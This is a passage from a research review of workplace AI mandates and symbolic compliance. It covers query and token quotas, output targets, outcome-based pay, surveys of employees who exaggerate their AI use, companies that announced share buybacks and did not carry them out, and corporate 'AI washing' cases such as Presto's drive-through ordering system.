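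Timing could explain some of the difference. Salespeople rushed to finish the quota at the end of the month, when a lost hour may reduce sales more than it would earlier, especially if customers are also closing orders then. Gong and colleagues say they cannot separate such explanations. Something else could also have changed in the branches that switched, and this is harder to rule out with eight branches than with the 42 that supplied the query counts. The rise is still useful evidence that the higher target was not helping sales, even if 7% is too precise an estimate of the harm.

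The January case note also reported that salespeople who sent more queries sold less. In the fuller analysis, the relation between total queries and sales is too weak to distinguish from chance. Repeated or off-task queries are associated with lower sales and other work-related queries with higher sales, so a manager could not tell from the total alone whether the assistant was helping.

### Token spend without a target

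Software companies more often count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and its provider charges for. Some employees have turned this into a competition, as on a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers at Meta (Fortune, 2026). Judging work by token counts assumes that people who use more tokens also produce more.

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, tested this assumption at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They matched the tokens that 404 engineers used in coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code) with the engineers' commits (saved sets of code changes) over five weeks in the summer of 2026. JetBrains set no spending target, so its engineers had little reason to waste tokens deliberately.

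The researchers compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, so that differences in skill or role between people would not affect the result. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. Weeks with twice the usual commits used only about 20% more tokens, so the relationship was weak in both directions. These associations may not be causal, because engineers chose how many tokens to use. If they were causal, a company that forced everyone to double their token use would get perhaps 10% more commits.

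Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th percentile. A manager who saw that one engineer had used a hundred times as many tokens as another would learn almost nothing about which had produced more code.

Much of the difference comes from how people work. Differences between individual engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly spending, and the heaviest third of users used 79% of all the tokens. An agent re-reads the earlier conversation and files at every step, so a long session uses many tokens even if it produces little. Text that the agents wrote made up less than 1% of the tokens. Engineers who moved to a newly released model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits, so a company's token count can jump after a release without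 anyone relying on AI more.

Not all of the spending that produced no commits was waste. By the researchers' best estimates, up to about two fifths of it did not vary with the number of commits in a week. In a staff survey, 89% of reports from respondents in technical roles described using an agent for something other than coding. Analysis, research and planning can be useful without leading to a commit. But 59% said that their work with the agent that week had produced "experiments and learning" with no tangible value yet. They may have been learning something that will prove useful later, or just enjoying themselves.

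JetBrains sells AI coding tools, some of the researchers work there, and some of the tokens may have been used to test its own products. None of this gives the researchers an obvious reason to find that token spending is a poor measure. Commits are also an incomplete measure of output, since they leave out review and design work. But when the researchers corrected for this using the number of changed lines, spending still rose much less than output did.

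Use varied enormously from person to person in the JetBrains figures, where there was no target. Under the medical-device company's quota, people's monthly totals clustered around one number and hardly anyone went far past it. Such evenness is a warning sign of symbolic compliance, even if it pleases an employer. Because use varies so much without a target, an employee who rarely uses the tool when nobody is counting is not necessarily resisting it.

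Counts of "adopters" depend just as much on the threshold used. When the software engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, the company said it had 40,000 weekly users of agents, and Yegge replied with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, since a few people account for most of the use. They suggest reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, because that share would not jump when a new model processes more text.

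### An order to double output

An employer can also set a target for what people produce with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (batches of code changes accepted into the product) per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

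The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers wrote about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 a month by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little of the change came directly after the email. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. In the researchers' main estimate, AI raised an individual's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it AI caused. Heavy users gained far more than average ones, and light users gained nothing.

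A public target gives people a reason to raise the count without doing more work, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this in four ways.

| Check | What padding would look like | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Output jumps for everyone soon after the order | It rose mainly as each developer took up AI |
| Size | Developers split their work into smaller pull requests | The median grew from 35 to 61 changed lines |
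| Type | Extra requests consist of routine upkeep | Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total |
| Hours | People work longer to reach the target | Extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain |

These checks are good at catching the padding that people did before AI, such as splitting one change into four, but weaker against padding that uses AI. A developer who asked an agent for extra changes just to raise the count would also start doing so when they adopted AI, and the agent could easily produce long ones. Bug fixes may also be repairs to faulty new code, though He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a fix than with a new feature. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise either. Most of the extra work was probably real, but nobody has measured what it was worth to customers.

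Human code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the company accepts it, did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were later 310, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. Automated reviewers, which the company adopted openly, covered most of the gap. But many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and it is difficult to tell from a log alone whether the reviewer read the change carefully.

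Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift, because the order rewarded writing code and did not count reviewing it. The order was still much better than the medical-device company's, because it named a task and measured something close to the work, and the company let people use as much AI as they wanted. But the company's monthly spending per developer on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while output rose about 1.7 times. Managers who measured progress by that spending would have overstated it more than tenfold.

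### Paying for results

If counting queries or tokens leads to waste, a company could pay for results instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, propose rewarding completed tasks that an independent test has verified, divided by what the computing cost. They compare this with a policy that rewards tokens. If Y is the number of verified tasks so far and C their cost, extra work that produces ΔY more tasks at an extra cost of ΔC improves the score only when

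ΔY/ΔC > Y/C.

Under a token target any extra use raises the score, whether or not it solves anything.

Researchers tested the idea with simulated employees. One language model played an employee supervising another model that did the work. The researchers told the employee either to keep the conversation going or to get a correct result using few tokens. On a set of software repairs, the two approaches solved about the same share of tasks, 48.8% and 48.2%, but the first used 21,100 tokens per task and the second used 9,400. In one repair, the first attempt was already correct, and the employee who kept asking for more checks used over four times as many tokens with no benefit.

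In another repair, however, the first attempt was faulty. The persistent employee asked whether older code would still work and got the fault fixed, while the thrifty one accepted the faulty version. On the hardest repairs, the thrifty approach solved 25% and the persistent approach 39.8%. Asking a second time can be padding or good practice, and a count of exact repeats does not distinguish the two.

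The simulation also tested instructions more than incentives. When Xu and colleagues gave the simulated employees the goal but no instructions on how to behave, the gain in efficiency was small and could have been due to chance. Real employees respond to money, boredom and their colleagues' opinions, so the study is weak evidence about what a bonus would do in an office.

People paid on the ratio of tasks completed to computing cost would learn to avoid hard tasks. If an engineer has completed ten tasks for 100 yuan of computing, an eleventh that costs 30 yuan would lower the engineer's score, because 1/30 is less than 10/100, even if that task were worth 5,000 yuan to the company.

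Xu and colleagues' more complete scheme gives each verified result a value, pays the employee a share of it, and fines employees who approve faulty work. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught should equal the damage. If a faulty delivery costs the company 1,000 yuan and auditors examine one in five, the fine would have to be 5,000 yuan, about half a month's average pay at the medical-device company. In the simulated accounts, employees under this scheme sent out 2.9 faulty results a week instead of 61.3, but they also held back about half of the correct ones.

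Programmers can often test their work reliably, and a sales department can count sales, although a salesperson's results also depend on the customers. A briefing note or a strategy paper is much harder to verify, and Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony to survive in offices that produce mostly such documents. A company that cannot test results is likely to count queries instead, so quotas will probably be most common in the offices where they do the least good.

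### First use and lasting use

The order at the medical-device company brought in people who might otherwise never have opened the assistant, and it also led people to make up queries. Its exact effect on first use is uncertain because it applied to every branch on the same day, which left none for comparison, and some newcomers might have tried the assistant that spring anyway. But only about one in seven employees had started using the assistant before the order, and three in ten started in the month after it, which is too sharp a change to be mostly coincidence.

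The share of staff who have ever tried a tool also reveals little about continued use, because it cannot fall even if everyone stops using the tool the next day. The logs don't show whether anyone read the answers either, since a salesperson who copied a pitch into an email left the same record as one who closed the window. The best sign that some people were learning is that staff who had not been working to the old target asked more work-related questions when that target was lowered.

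A company could learn more by removing the quota in some randomly chosen branches while keeping the assistant available. Staff who were still using it for their work after three months would have adopted it. If use fell back to its March 2025 level, the company would know that the quota had mostly produced queries rather than adoption.

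## Surveys and company accounts of workplace mandates

Few employers let researchers read their usage logs. For most companies that have told staff to use AI, the evidence comes from press reports, the companies' own announcements, and surveys that ask employees whether they pretend to use it.

### From token leaderboards to spending caps

Until the spring of 2026, many large American companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes firms that ranked employees by token use on leaderboards, a contest called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon had such a leaderboard. Meta had an internal competition that rewarded token use, according to *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) excerpts a Washington Post article on other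 workplaces, which required staff to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

Leaderboards encourage more waste than minimums. A worker can stop after reaching a minimum, as many at the medical-device company did, but a leaderboard has no such stopping point. If two engineers each have good uses for $100 worth of tokens a month, one can move ahead by spending $110, and the other can respond by spending $120. Their employer pays for the tokens, and agents can run overnight, so competing takes the engineers almost no money or effort.

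Some of the encouragement came from people who profit from token use. ABC News quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 in tokens. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells tokens, said in May that he was excited to see what "tokenmaxxing startups" would do.

Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company said that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. Constantin reports that the firms keenest on AI were spending $7,500 per employee per month. Companies' total bills had tripled even though the price of a token had fallen sharply, because agents call a model repeatedly. Uber used up its AI budget. By mid-June 2026, Uber, Meta, AT&T and Walmart were limiting their employees' use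 of AI, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard.

Cost seems to have prompted this reversal more than any finding about what the tokens had achieved. Meyer and Rowan expected head offices to avoid looking closely at results, but a head office still has to look at its bills. An employer that pays a flat fee per licence doesn't see its bill rise when staff waste tokens, so it may keep a useless mandate going for longer. A company also learns little about the work from a cap. A cap makes padding less attractive because wasted tokens use up a limited allowance, but it restricts useful work as well.

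Several critics in these reports had products to sell. Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned about tokenmaxxing while promoting Microsoft's own approach. Alex Karp, who said that businesses were "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value, runs Palantir, which sells software to businesses. The caps are better evidence than the critics' remarks, because companies that had praised heavy use had to reverse their position in front of their own staff.

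### Amazon's October guidance

On 27 October 2026 Amazon revised its description of what it expects from software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) put the outcome of the work above the choice of tools. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) connects the change to the company's earlier decision to shut down its leaderboard because of tokenmaxxing.

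Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, an adviser's commentary on the memo, highlights the instruction that engineers whose work gains nothing from current AI tools should document why, tell their peers and take it to their manager. The memo calls this "a finding, not a failing". Most mandates leave people who find the tool useless to pad their usage, hide the problem or refuse to use it. Amazon instead asks them for the information that a head office most needs and seldom gets.

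The same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption, the level that one engineer in ten falls below, to find teams that are not embracing the tools. It also warns that individuals who do not adopt them are falling behind. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* quotes the memo's prediction that AI "will be at the center of software engineering practice". An engineer who reports that AI doesn't help may therefore be among those managers are watching. Neely argues that when adoption figures affect careers, people share negative findings only in private. Amazon could check for this by comparing the later promotions of engineers who reported such findings with those of similar engineers who did not.

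Amazon's memo describes token counts and adoption rates as deeply flawed measures but reports that they correlate well with the outcomes that matter today. At JetBrains the correlation was weak. Even where the correlation is strong, it may not last once people have a reason to raise the count.

### Staff who say they exaggerate

Several companies have asked workers whether they fake AI use or knowledge. WalkMe (2025) and WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) report two rounds of a survey of Americans who use AI at work. WalkMe, part of the software company SAP, sells software that guides employees through other programs. McEachran's *Faking it* (2026) reports a survey by Visier, which sells workforce analytics. Akhavan's *The AI Skills Bubble* presents one by GCheck, the background-screening company Akhavan founded. HRTech Cube's *79% of Tech Pros Fake AI Knowledge, Pluralsight Study Finds*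 covers one by Pluralsight, which sells technical training.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralsight, 2025 | 1,200 technology staff and decision-makers, US and UK | Pretending to know more about AI than they do | 79% |
| WalkMe, July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Having pretended to know how to use AI in a meeting or presentation | 45% |
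| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Having pretended to know AI in a meeting | 28% |
| WalkMe, June 2026 | The same people | Having pretended to be more skilled with AI than they are | 33% |
| Visier, September 2026 | 1,000 US workers | Exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders | 48% |
| GCheck, 2026 | 1,500 US workers | Exaggerating their AI skills | 63% |

The shares range from 28% to 79%, so they can't all measure the same habit. Pluralsight asked people in technology jobs, who would be more embarrassed than a bookkeeper to know little about AI. WalkMe asked about one act in meetings, while GCheck asked about every way of sounding more skilled than you are. Someone who once pretended to understand a colleague's mention of prompts counts the same as someone who invented a year of experience.

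Most of the questions are also about skill, whereas symbolic compliance is about use. A clerk who is modest about her skill can still send 130 pointless queries a month. Only Visier asked about exaggerated use, but it combined use with expertise in one question, so it is unclear how many of its 48% exaggerated their use.

Each sponsor also found a problem that its own product addresses. WalkMe concludes that workers want guidance built into the tools they already use. GCheck's *63% of Workers Admit to Exaggerating AI Skills* reports that 64% of workers said their employer had never tried to verify their AI skills, and that nearly half wanted it to test them. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides whether to publish, and it has little reason to publicize a survey in which hardly anyone exaggerated. Wilson (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit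 to exaggerating AI skills at work*, covers a report involving TD Bank, which has less to gain from the answer. The report's figure is close to WalkMe's 33%.

Survey answers about exaggerating AI use may also be inaccurate. An employee who misleads a manager may not admit it in a survey either, which would make the figures too low. Someone rushing through an online questionnaire for a small payment may tick "yes" without thinking, which would make them too high. Survey researchers can get around the first problem with a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half does the same with those four plus "I have exaggerated how much I use AI". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% have exaggerated, and no individual has had to admit it. The shares in the table come from direct admissions.

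### Executives who call their strategy a show

In a survey by WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents, three quarters of executives said that their company's AI strategy was more for show than for actual internal guidance. WRITER hired the research firm Workplace Intelligence to run the survey, which covered 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany from December 2025 to January 2026. A testimonial on Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* page about the project praises the firm's ability to "correctly predict and plug into the zeitgeist", which is not a reason to trust its measurements.

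Other answers suggest that the executives agreed rather easily. In the same survey, 97% said AI had been beneficial and 48% felt adoption at their company had been a massive disappointment, so at least 45% must have said both. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. If WRITER had asked half of the executives whether the strategy gave staff useful guidance, many might have agreed with that too.

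Executives who say their company's AI strategy is for show may not mean that its AI systems are too. They might mean that the published strategy is a document to impress investors, while the engineers do more sensible work. Or they might be thinking of a rival's pet project, since 56% said that AI had caused power struggles and disruption at their organisation. Even so, executives have good reason to call their strategy serious, so an admission that it is for show deserves some weight. Employees have similar doubts. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 53.6% said they had felt that a senior leader did not fully understand the AI strategy that leader was championing.

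WRITER found that 64% of chief executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead their company through the change to AI, and it describes growing pressure on them from boards. Their position is much like that of the permits office manager, who has to show the mayor something by December.

Survey sponsors sometimes describe ordinary behaviour as rebellion. WRITER reports that 29% of employees sabotage their company's AI strategy, but its examples include using unapproved tools, which people who are enthusiastic about AI also do when the official chatbot is bad. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 78% of AI users had used tools their employer did not provide. WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), which draws on responses from 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, reports that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by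 hand at least once in the past 30 days. WalkMe calls this outright rejection, but the figure includes workers who did so only once. The 33% who had not used AI at all are more informative.

### Whether faking has fallen

In August 2026 WalkMe reported that the share of workers who admitted pretending to know AI in a meeting had dropped from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year. The share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. If these were random samples, chance would rarely produce a drop of more than about four points, so these drops were probably not due to chance alone.

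WalkMe's explanation is that workers have become more comfortable with AI. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that they are overconfident and no longer need to fake competence because they sincerely believe they have it. Some 90% said they felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. That is poor evidence of overconfidence, because skilled users also correct and repeat their requests. After another year of practice, some of the confidence is presumably deserved.

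The mix of respondents may also have changed. Both rounds surveyed only people who used AI at work, and that group was growing. In the 2026 survey, 45% of Gen Z workers said they had pretended to be more skilled than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers, so an influx of older users would lower the average even if no one became more honest. Visier's figure of 48% a few months later does not show a rebound, because Visier asked a different question.

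The fall is still more believable than most figures in these surveys, because WalkMe asked about the same behaviour twice and the result did little to support its sales pitch. Its press release led with the "confidence trap" and mentioned the fall further down.

### Why people pretend

The simplest motive for symbolic compliance is fear of losing one's job, and employers have given people reason to be afraid. In WRITER's survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion, and 60% planned to lay off people who can't or won't use it. Among GCheck's respondents, 46% feared losing their job if they lacked AI skills.

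Fear also gives people a reason to avoid making the tool work. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg about employers that want staff to put their knowledge into a shared AI system. The better staff teach the system, the easier it becomes to cut a team from ten people to three. According to the Miami Herald, 45% of the workers GCheck surveyed said they had exaggerated their concerns about the risks of AI, and over half had deliberately kept to manual methods. An employee who fears being dismissed for not using AI, and being replaced if it works, has an incentive to appear keen while changing as little as possible.

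Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School give more weight to people's sense of who they are at work. Narayandas describes the reaction to Dunham (2026), in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, as "I will smile, but I will not adopt". The two professors call this symbolic adoption and trace it to three threats:

| Threat | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
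| Role compression | The title and salary stay, but the machine takes over the work that made the person valuable | An AI system draws up a recruiter's shortlist and runs the first evaluation |
| Control shift | The work remains, but the decision moves to the algorithm | The system, and no longer the recruiter, picks the top candidate |
| Span erosion | The person still decides, but over less of the process | A manager joins a decision only when the system flags a problem |

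This could explain why even people with secure jobs resist, as some Pennsylvania judges did when a tool affected their discretion. It also implies that a promise of no layoffs would not be enough. Narayandas says such reactions are not economic decisions, but one of his own examples looks economic. Salespeople refused to enter data into the first sales software because they feared exposing how they won deals. A salesperson whose methods are secret is harder to replace, so secrecy protects income as well as identity.

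The wish to please employers is harder to separate from fear. Visier's researchers think that people overstate their skills because they believe their employers want to hear it, and 45% of its respondents felt pressure to use AI tools. Andrea Derler of Visier told McEachran that people are more likely to overstate their skills where employers have set mandates, or where staff feel that managers judge them on how they engage with AI. The cause could run in either direction, since employers may issue mandates because their staff were already reluctant. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, in the article that Slashdot excerpts, says that a mandate may raise productivity at first, but that employees later feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking. He suggests that employers invite staff to experiment and share what worked.

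### Reasons to hide real use

The surveys also found many people doing the opposite and hiding their use of AI. In July 2025, 49% of WalkMe's respondents said that, to avoid judgement, they had claimed not to use AI. Fortune (2025) reported that 53.4% of top executives hid their use. Among Gen Z workers, about 55% had pretended to understand AI and about 62% had hidden using it, so at least about 17% must have done both.

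WalkMe's wording is unclear here. In its first release, it describes that 62% as workers who hid their use "altogether", while Fortune describes them as people who completed work with AI and pretended it was all their own effort. In its later release, WalkMe puts the share who passed off AI work as their own in 2025 at 48.7%, almost identical to the share who had "claimed not to use AI". These look like several descriptions of one question. The wording matters because denying that you use AI is a lie, but sending a report without mentioning the chatbot may only be an omission.

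People who hide their use of AI have a reason to do so. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona and a co-author found that people who disclosed relying on AI consistently seemed less trustworthy. The effect was slightly weaker among evaluators with a positive view of technology.

Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, with Roman Briker of the German business school WHU, tested managers with real money. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes their method. The team first recruited workers to write a social media post and report how many minutes it took. A commercial detector classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. The team then told 392 full-time managers the detector's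 verdict, without showing them the post, and asked them to choose:

- If the manager relied on the reported time and it was honest, the manager got $1.50 and the worker $0.75.
- If the manager relied on it and the worker had exaggerated, the manager got nothing and the worker up to $1.50.
- If the manager paid to check, the manager got $1.00.

A manager who cared only about money should rely on a report if it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest, because 1.50 × 2/3 = 1.00. The probability that managers relied on a worker was 68% for workers who had written the post themselves, 24% for those who had used AI, and 11% for plagiarists.

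Part of this suspicion was reasonable. The game depended on whether a worker had exaggerated the time spent on the post, and someone who got it from a chatbot in two minutes has more room to exaggerate than someone who spent twenty minutes writing. But trust also fell on standard questionnaires, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was. The managers learned of the AI use from a detector, but Schilke's experiments suggest that workers disclosing it themselves doesn't solve the problem.

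The penalty persisted when supervisors used AI themselves and whether or not the task was important. Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר* ("Study"), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that it also persisted where the organisation merely allowed AI, but shrank and was no longer statistically significant where the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty held even at workplaces that encourage AI. Dolan and Blizovsky both report the statistical result, so their version is more likely to be right, although a penalty too small to detect may have remained.

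This is a point in favour of mandates, because an order to use AI makes clear to managers that employees who use it are following policy, and it could lead honest users to disclose their use. However, the encouragement in the experiments came without a quota or a fine. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes work by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers on how mistrust of an organisation discourages people from being open about AI. Staff who suspect that their employer is counting queries to decide whom to dismiss may not trust its encouragement.

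### What the logs confirm

The logs from the medical-device company support the surveys' finding that people inflate their AI use when a manager counts it. They also support Derler's link between inflated use and mandates, since padding fell sharply when the target halved. That drop came from a change in the mandate, so it doesn't show whether the faking in WalkMe's survey fell because people had become more comfortable.

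Logs don't record whether someone overstated a skill in a meeting or whether an executive thinks the company's strategy is for show. They also don't show why an employee padded their use, since fear, wounded pride and eagerness to please all leave the same record. A survey could measure exaggerated use much better by asking employees how often they had used a tool in the past week and, with their consent, comparing their answers with their logs.

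If, as the surveys suggest, most employees who use AI also use tools that their employer did not provide, the logs miss part of their use, perhaps the most useful part. Some of the medical-device company's staff who sent no queries may have been using a free chatbot on their own phones.

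## Company claims compared with company records

Researchers who have no usage logs to check survey answers against can compare listed companies' public claims about AI with records of their hiring, patents and spending. Regulators can also read a company's internal messages. Management scholars had already made this kind of comparison for a promise that is much easier to check than one about AI.

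### Buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to its investors and usually pushes up the share price. From the late 1980s, American investors pressed for buybacks, partly to stop managers from wasting the cash. DuPont's finance chief told Forbes in 1997 that many institutions were pushing the company to buy back shares. A buyback plan sets the number of shares a company may buy but doesn't oblige it to buy any.

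Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. On average, a company bought back 9% of the shares available under its buyback plan each year. The companies' earlier plans had left 57% of the shares unbought.

Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by also chairing it or because most directors had joined later. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not carried out their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac argue that people learned through these connections that an empty plan could be useful. An office told to adopt AI could similarly learn that a chatbot nobody used had satisfied the mayor of the next town.

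Westphal and Zajac call internal politics a strong predictor, but a chief executive's power had little effect by itself. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the yearly figure from 9% to about 8.6%. Power mattered more when combined with connections to other companies. Under a chief executive of average power, the yearly figure was about two percentage points lower if the connected companies had bought nothing than if they had bought everything they announced. The difference was about 3.5 points under a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful.

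Large institutional investors had demanded buybacks, yet companies in which they owned more shares carried out less of their buyback plans. This link weakened in the fullest version of the analysis and could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that those who demand a policy also check whether companies carry it out.

A company may announce a buyback sincerely and still not finish it. CFA Institute (2016) summarises a model in which a badly undervalued company announces a buyback, the market immediately corrects its share price, and the company no longer needs to buy the shares. In *Study*, a University of Illinois news release, the finance professor David Ikenberry says that companies rarely announce buybacks they don't intend to carry out. The model's explanation does not apply to an office with an unused AI system, because announcing the system does not shorten the office's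 queue.

From January 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, required companies to report their actual share purchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. This supports the prediction that weak inspection encourages symbolic compliance. No equivalent rule covers AI. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), American companies disclosed information about their AI projects voluntarily, so researchers have to find another way to measure what companies actually did.

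### Scoring talk against action

Studies of AI washing, or overstating AI use to outsiders, use various substitutes for company records. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) covers American companies, while *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) and *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* cover Chinese ones. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju asks whether pressure from technological rivals makes companies overstate their AI investments or understate them to keep secrets from competitors.

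| Study | Measure of talk | Measure of action | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | AI terms in managers' prepared remarks to investors | Share of jobs whose descriptions in employees' résumés contain AI terms | 721 US companies outside the technology sector, 2016 to mid-2024 |
| *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* | A score for AI rhetoric | Patents, AI assets on the balance sheet and pay of technical staff | Chinese listed companies |
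| *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* | AI wording in annual reports | AI patents | Chinese listed companies, 34,924 yearly records, 2015 to 2024 |
| Ju | Rank among companies for reported AI investment | Rank for investment | Public companies |

Li built a new list of AI terms for each year, then used ChatGPT to keep only passages in which a company described current in-house work that needed staff with AI skills. Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, mainly because large, established companies did more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, talking more than usual did not predict more AI staff at any point in the next two years, although it had before 2019.

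A later conference poster for Li's *AI Washing* counts 246 incidents between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its own AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. Smaller companies and manufacturers were more likely to do this. The count does not show what share of companies' AI claims these incidents represent.

Money seems to be the main motive. When a company talked about AI one standard deviation more than average, its shares gained about 0.2% in the three days around the call, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. The gain turned into a loss of 1.9% within a year, whereas having more AI staff was associated with a gain of 9.3%. Empty talk therefore pays only for people who benefit from the share price soon afterwards. Companies talked more about AI in the week before they sold new shares, but their hiring did not rise to match. After ChatGPT's release, companies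 whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk much more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain, but the difference in hiring was close to zero.

The measures could miss real AI use. Li's filter dropped companies that relied on suppliers, so a company that bought a good product and trained its existing staff to use it would score zero for both talk and action. Employees also write their own résumés, and surveys suggest that many exaggerate their AI skills. Noisy measures tend to hide real relationships, which could help explain the main finding that talk and hiring are unrelated. But AI staffing predicted later AI patents, and talk moved share prices, so neither measure is only noise.

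The results also depend on which words are counted. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* finds no detectable link between the number of AI keywords in a company's text and its later AI patents, but does find a link between those patents and the company's claims about its own activity. Li, however, found that talk about in-house work had a slightly negative relationship with patents, even after similar filtering. Researchers increasingly use language models to make such judgements. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a small one because there were too many documents to classify by hand. Any systematic mistake a model makes becomes part of the score.

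Ju's measure can show which companies exaggerate more than others, but not how common exaggeration is. It ranks companies in tenths for disclosure and for investment, then subtracts each company's investment rank from its disclosure rank. If every company doubled its claims without investing more, the ranks would stay the same and the measure would not detect the new exaggeration.

The Chinese results broadly resemble the American ones. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, companies with the widest gaps between talk and action beat the market for three to six months after they disclosed their AI plans. Gaps were wider among companies that were short of money. Industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality invention patents.

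*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites studies that put the frequency of large gaps in China at 12% to 15%, and higher in industries that the state subsidises. These figures depend on what researchers count as a large gap. The paper attributes the higher frequency to weak market discipline in those industries, but the companies there also depend on a state that wants to see AI adopted. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing subsidised companies whose local government set AI targets with those whose local government did not.

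### What regulators found inside companies

Regulators can sometimes prove the gap between talk and action that researchers infer from outside. The first two American cases of AI washing concerned investment advisers. Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". SEC (2024) reports that Delphia did not have the capabilities it advertised and that Global Predictions had also misled clients. The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings.

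Presto sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every system it had in restaurants until September 2022 ran on another company's technology, which Presto called its own. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors in five official filings that the product eliminated human order taking, but the software turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India typed in every order. In a more advanced version, tested from June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

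Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the workers abroad. British councils had similarly counted phone calls as electronic services, but the government published that definition. Presto's executives knew that their own definition could mislead. One warned in January 2023 that the company was quoting accuracy figures to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the SEC's investigation. The D&O Diary, a legal blog, reports that Presto paid no civil penalty, though investors had put about $65 million into two share sales during the period.

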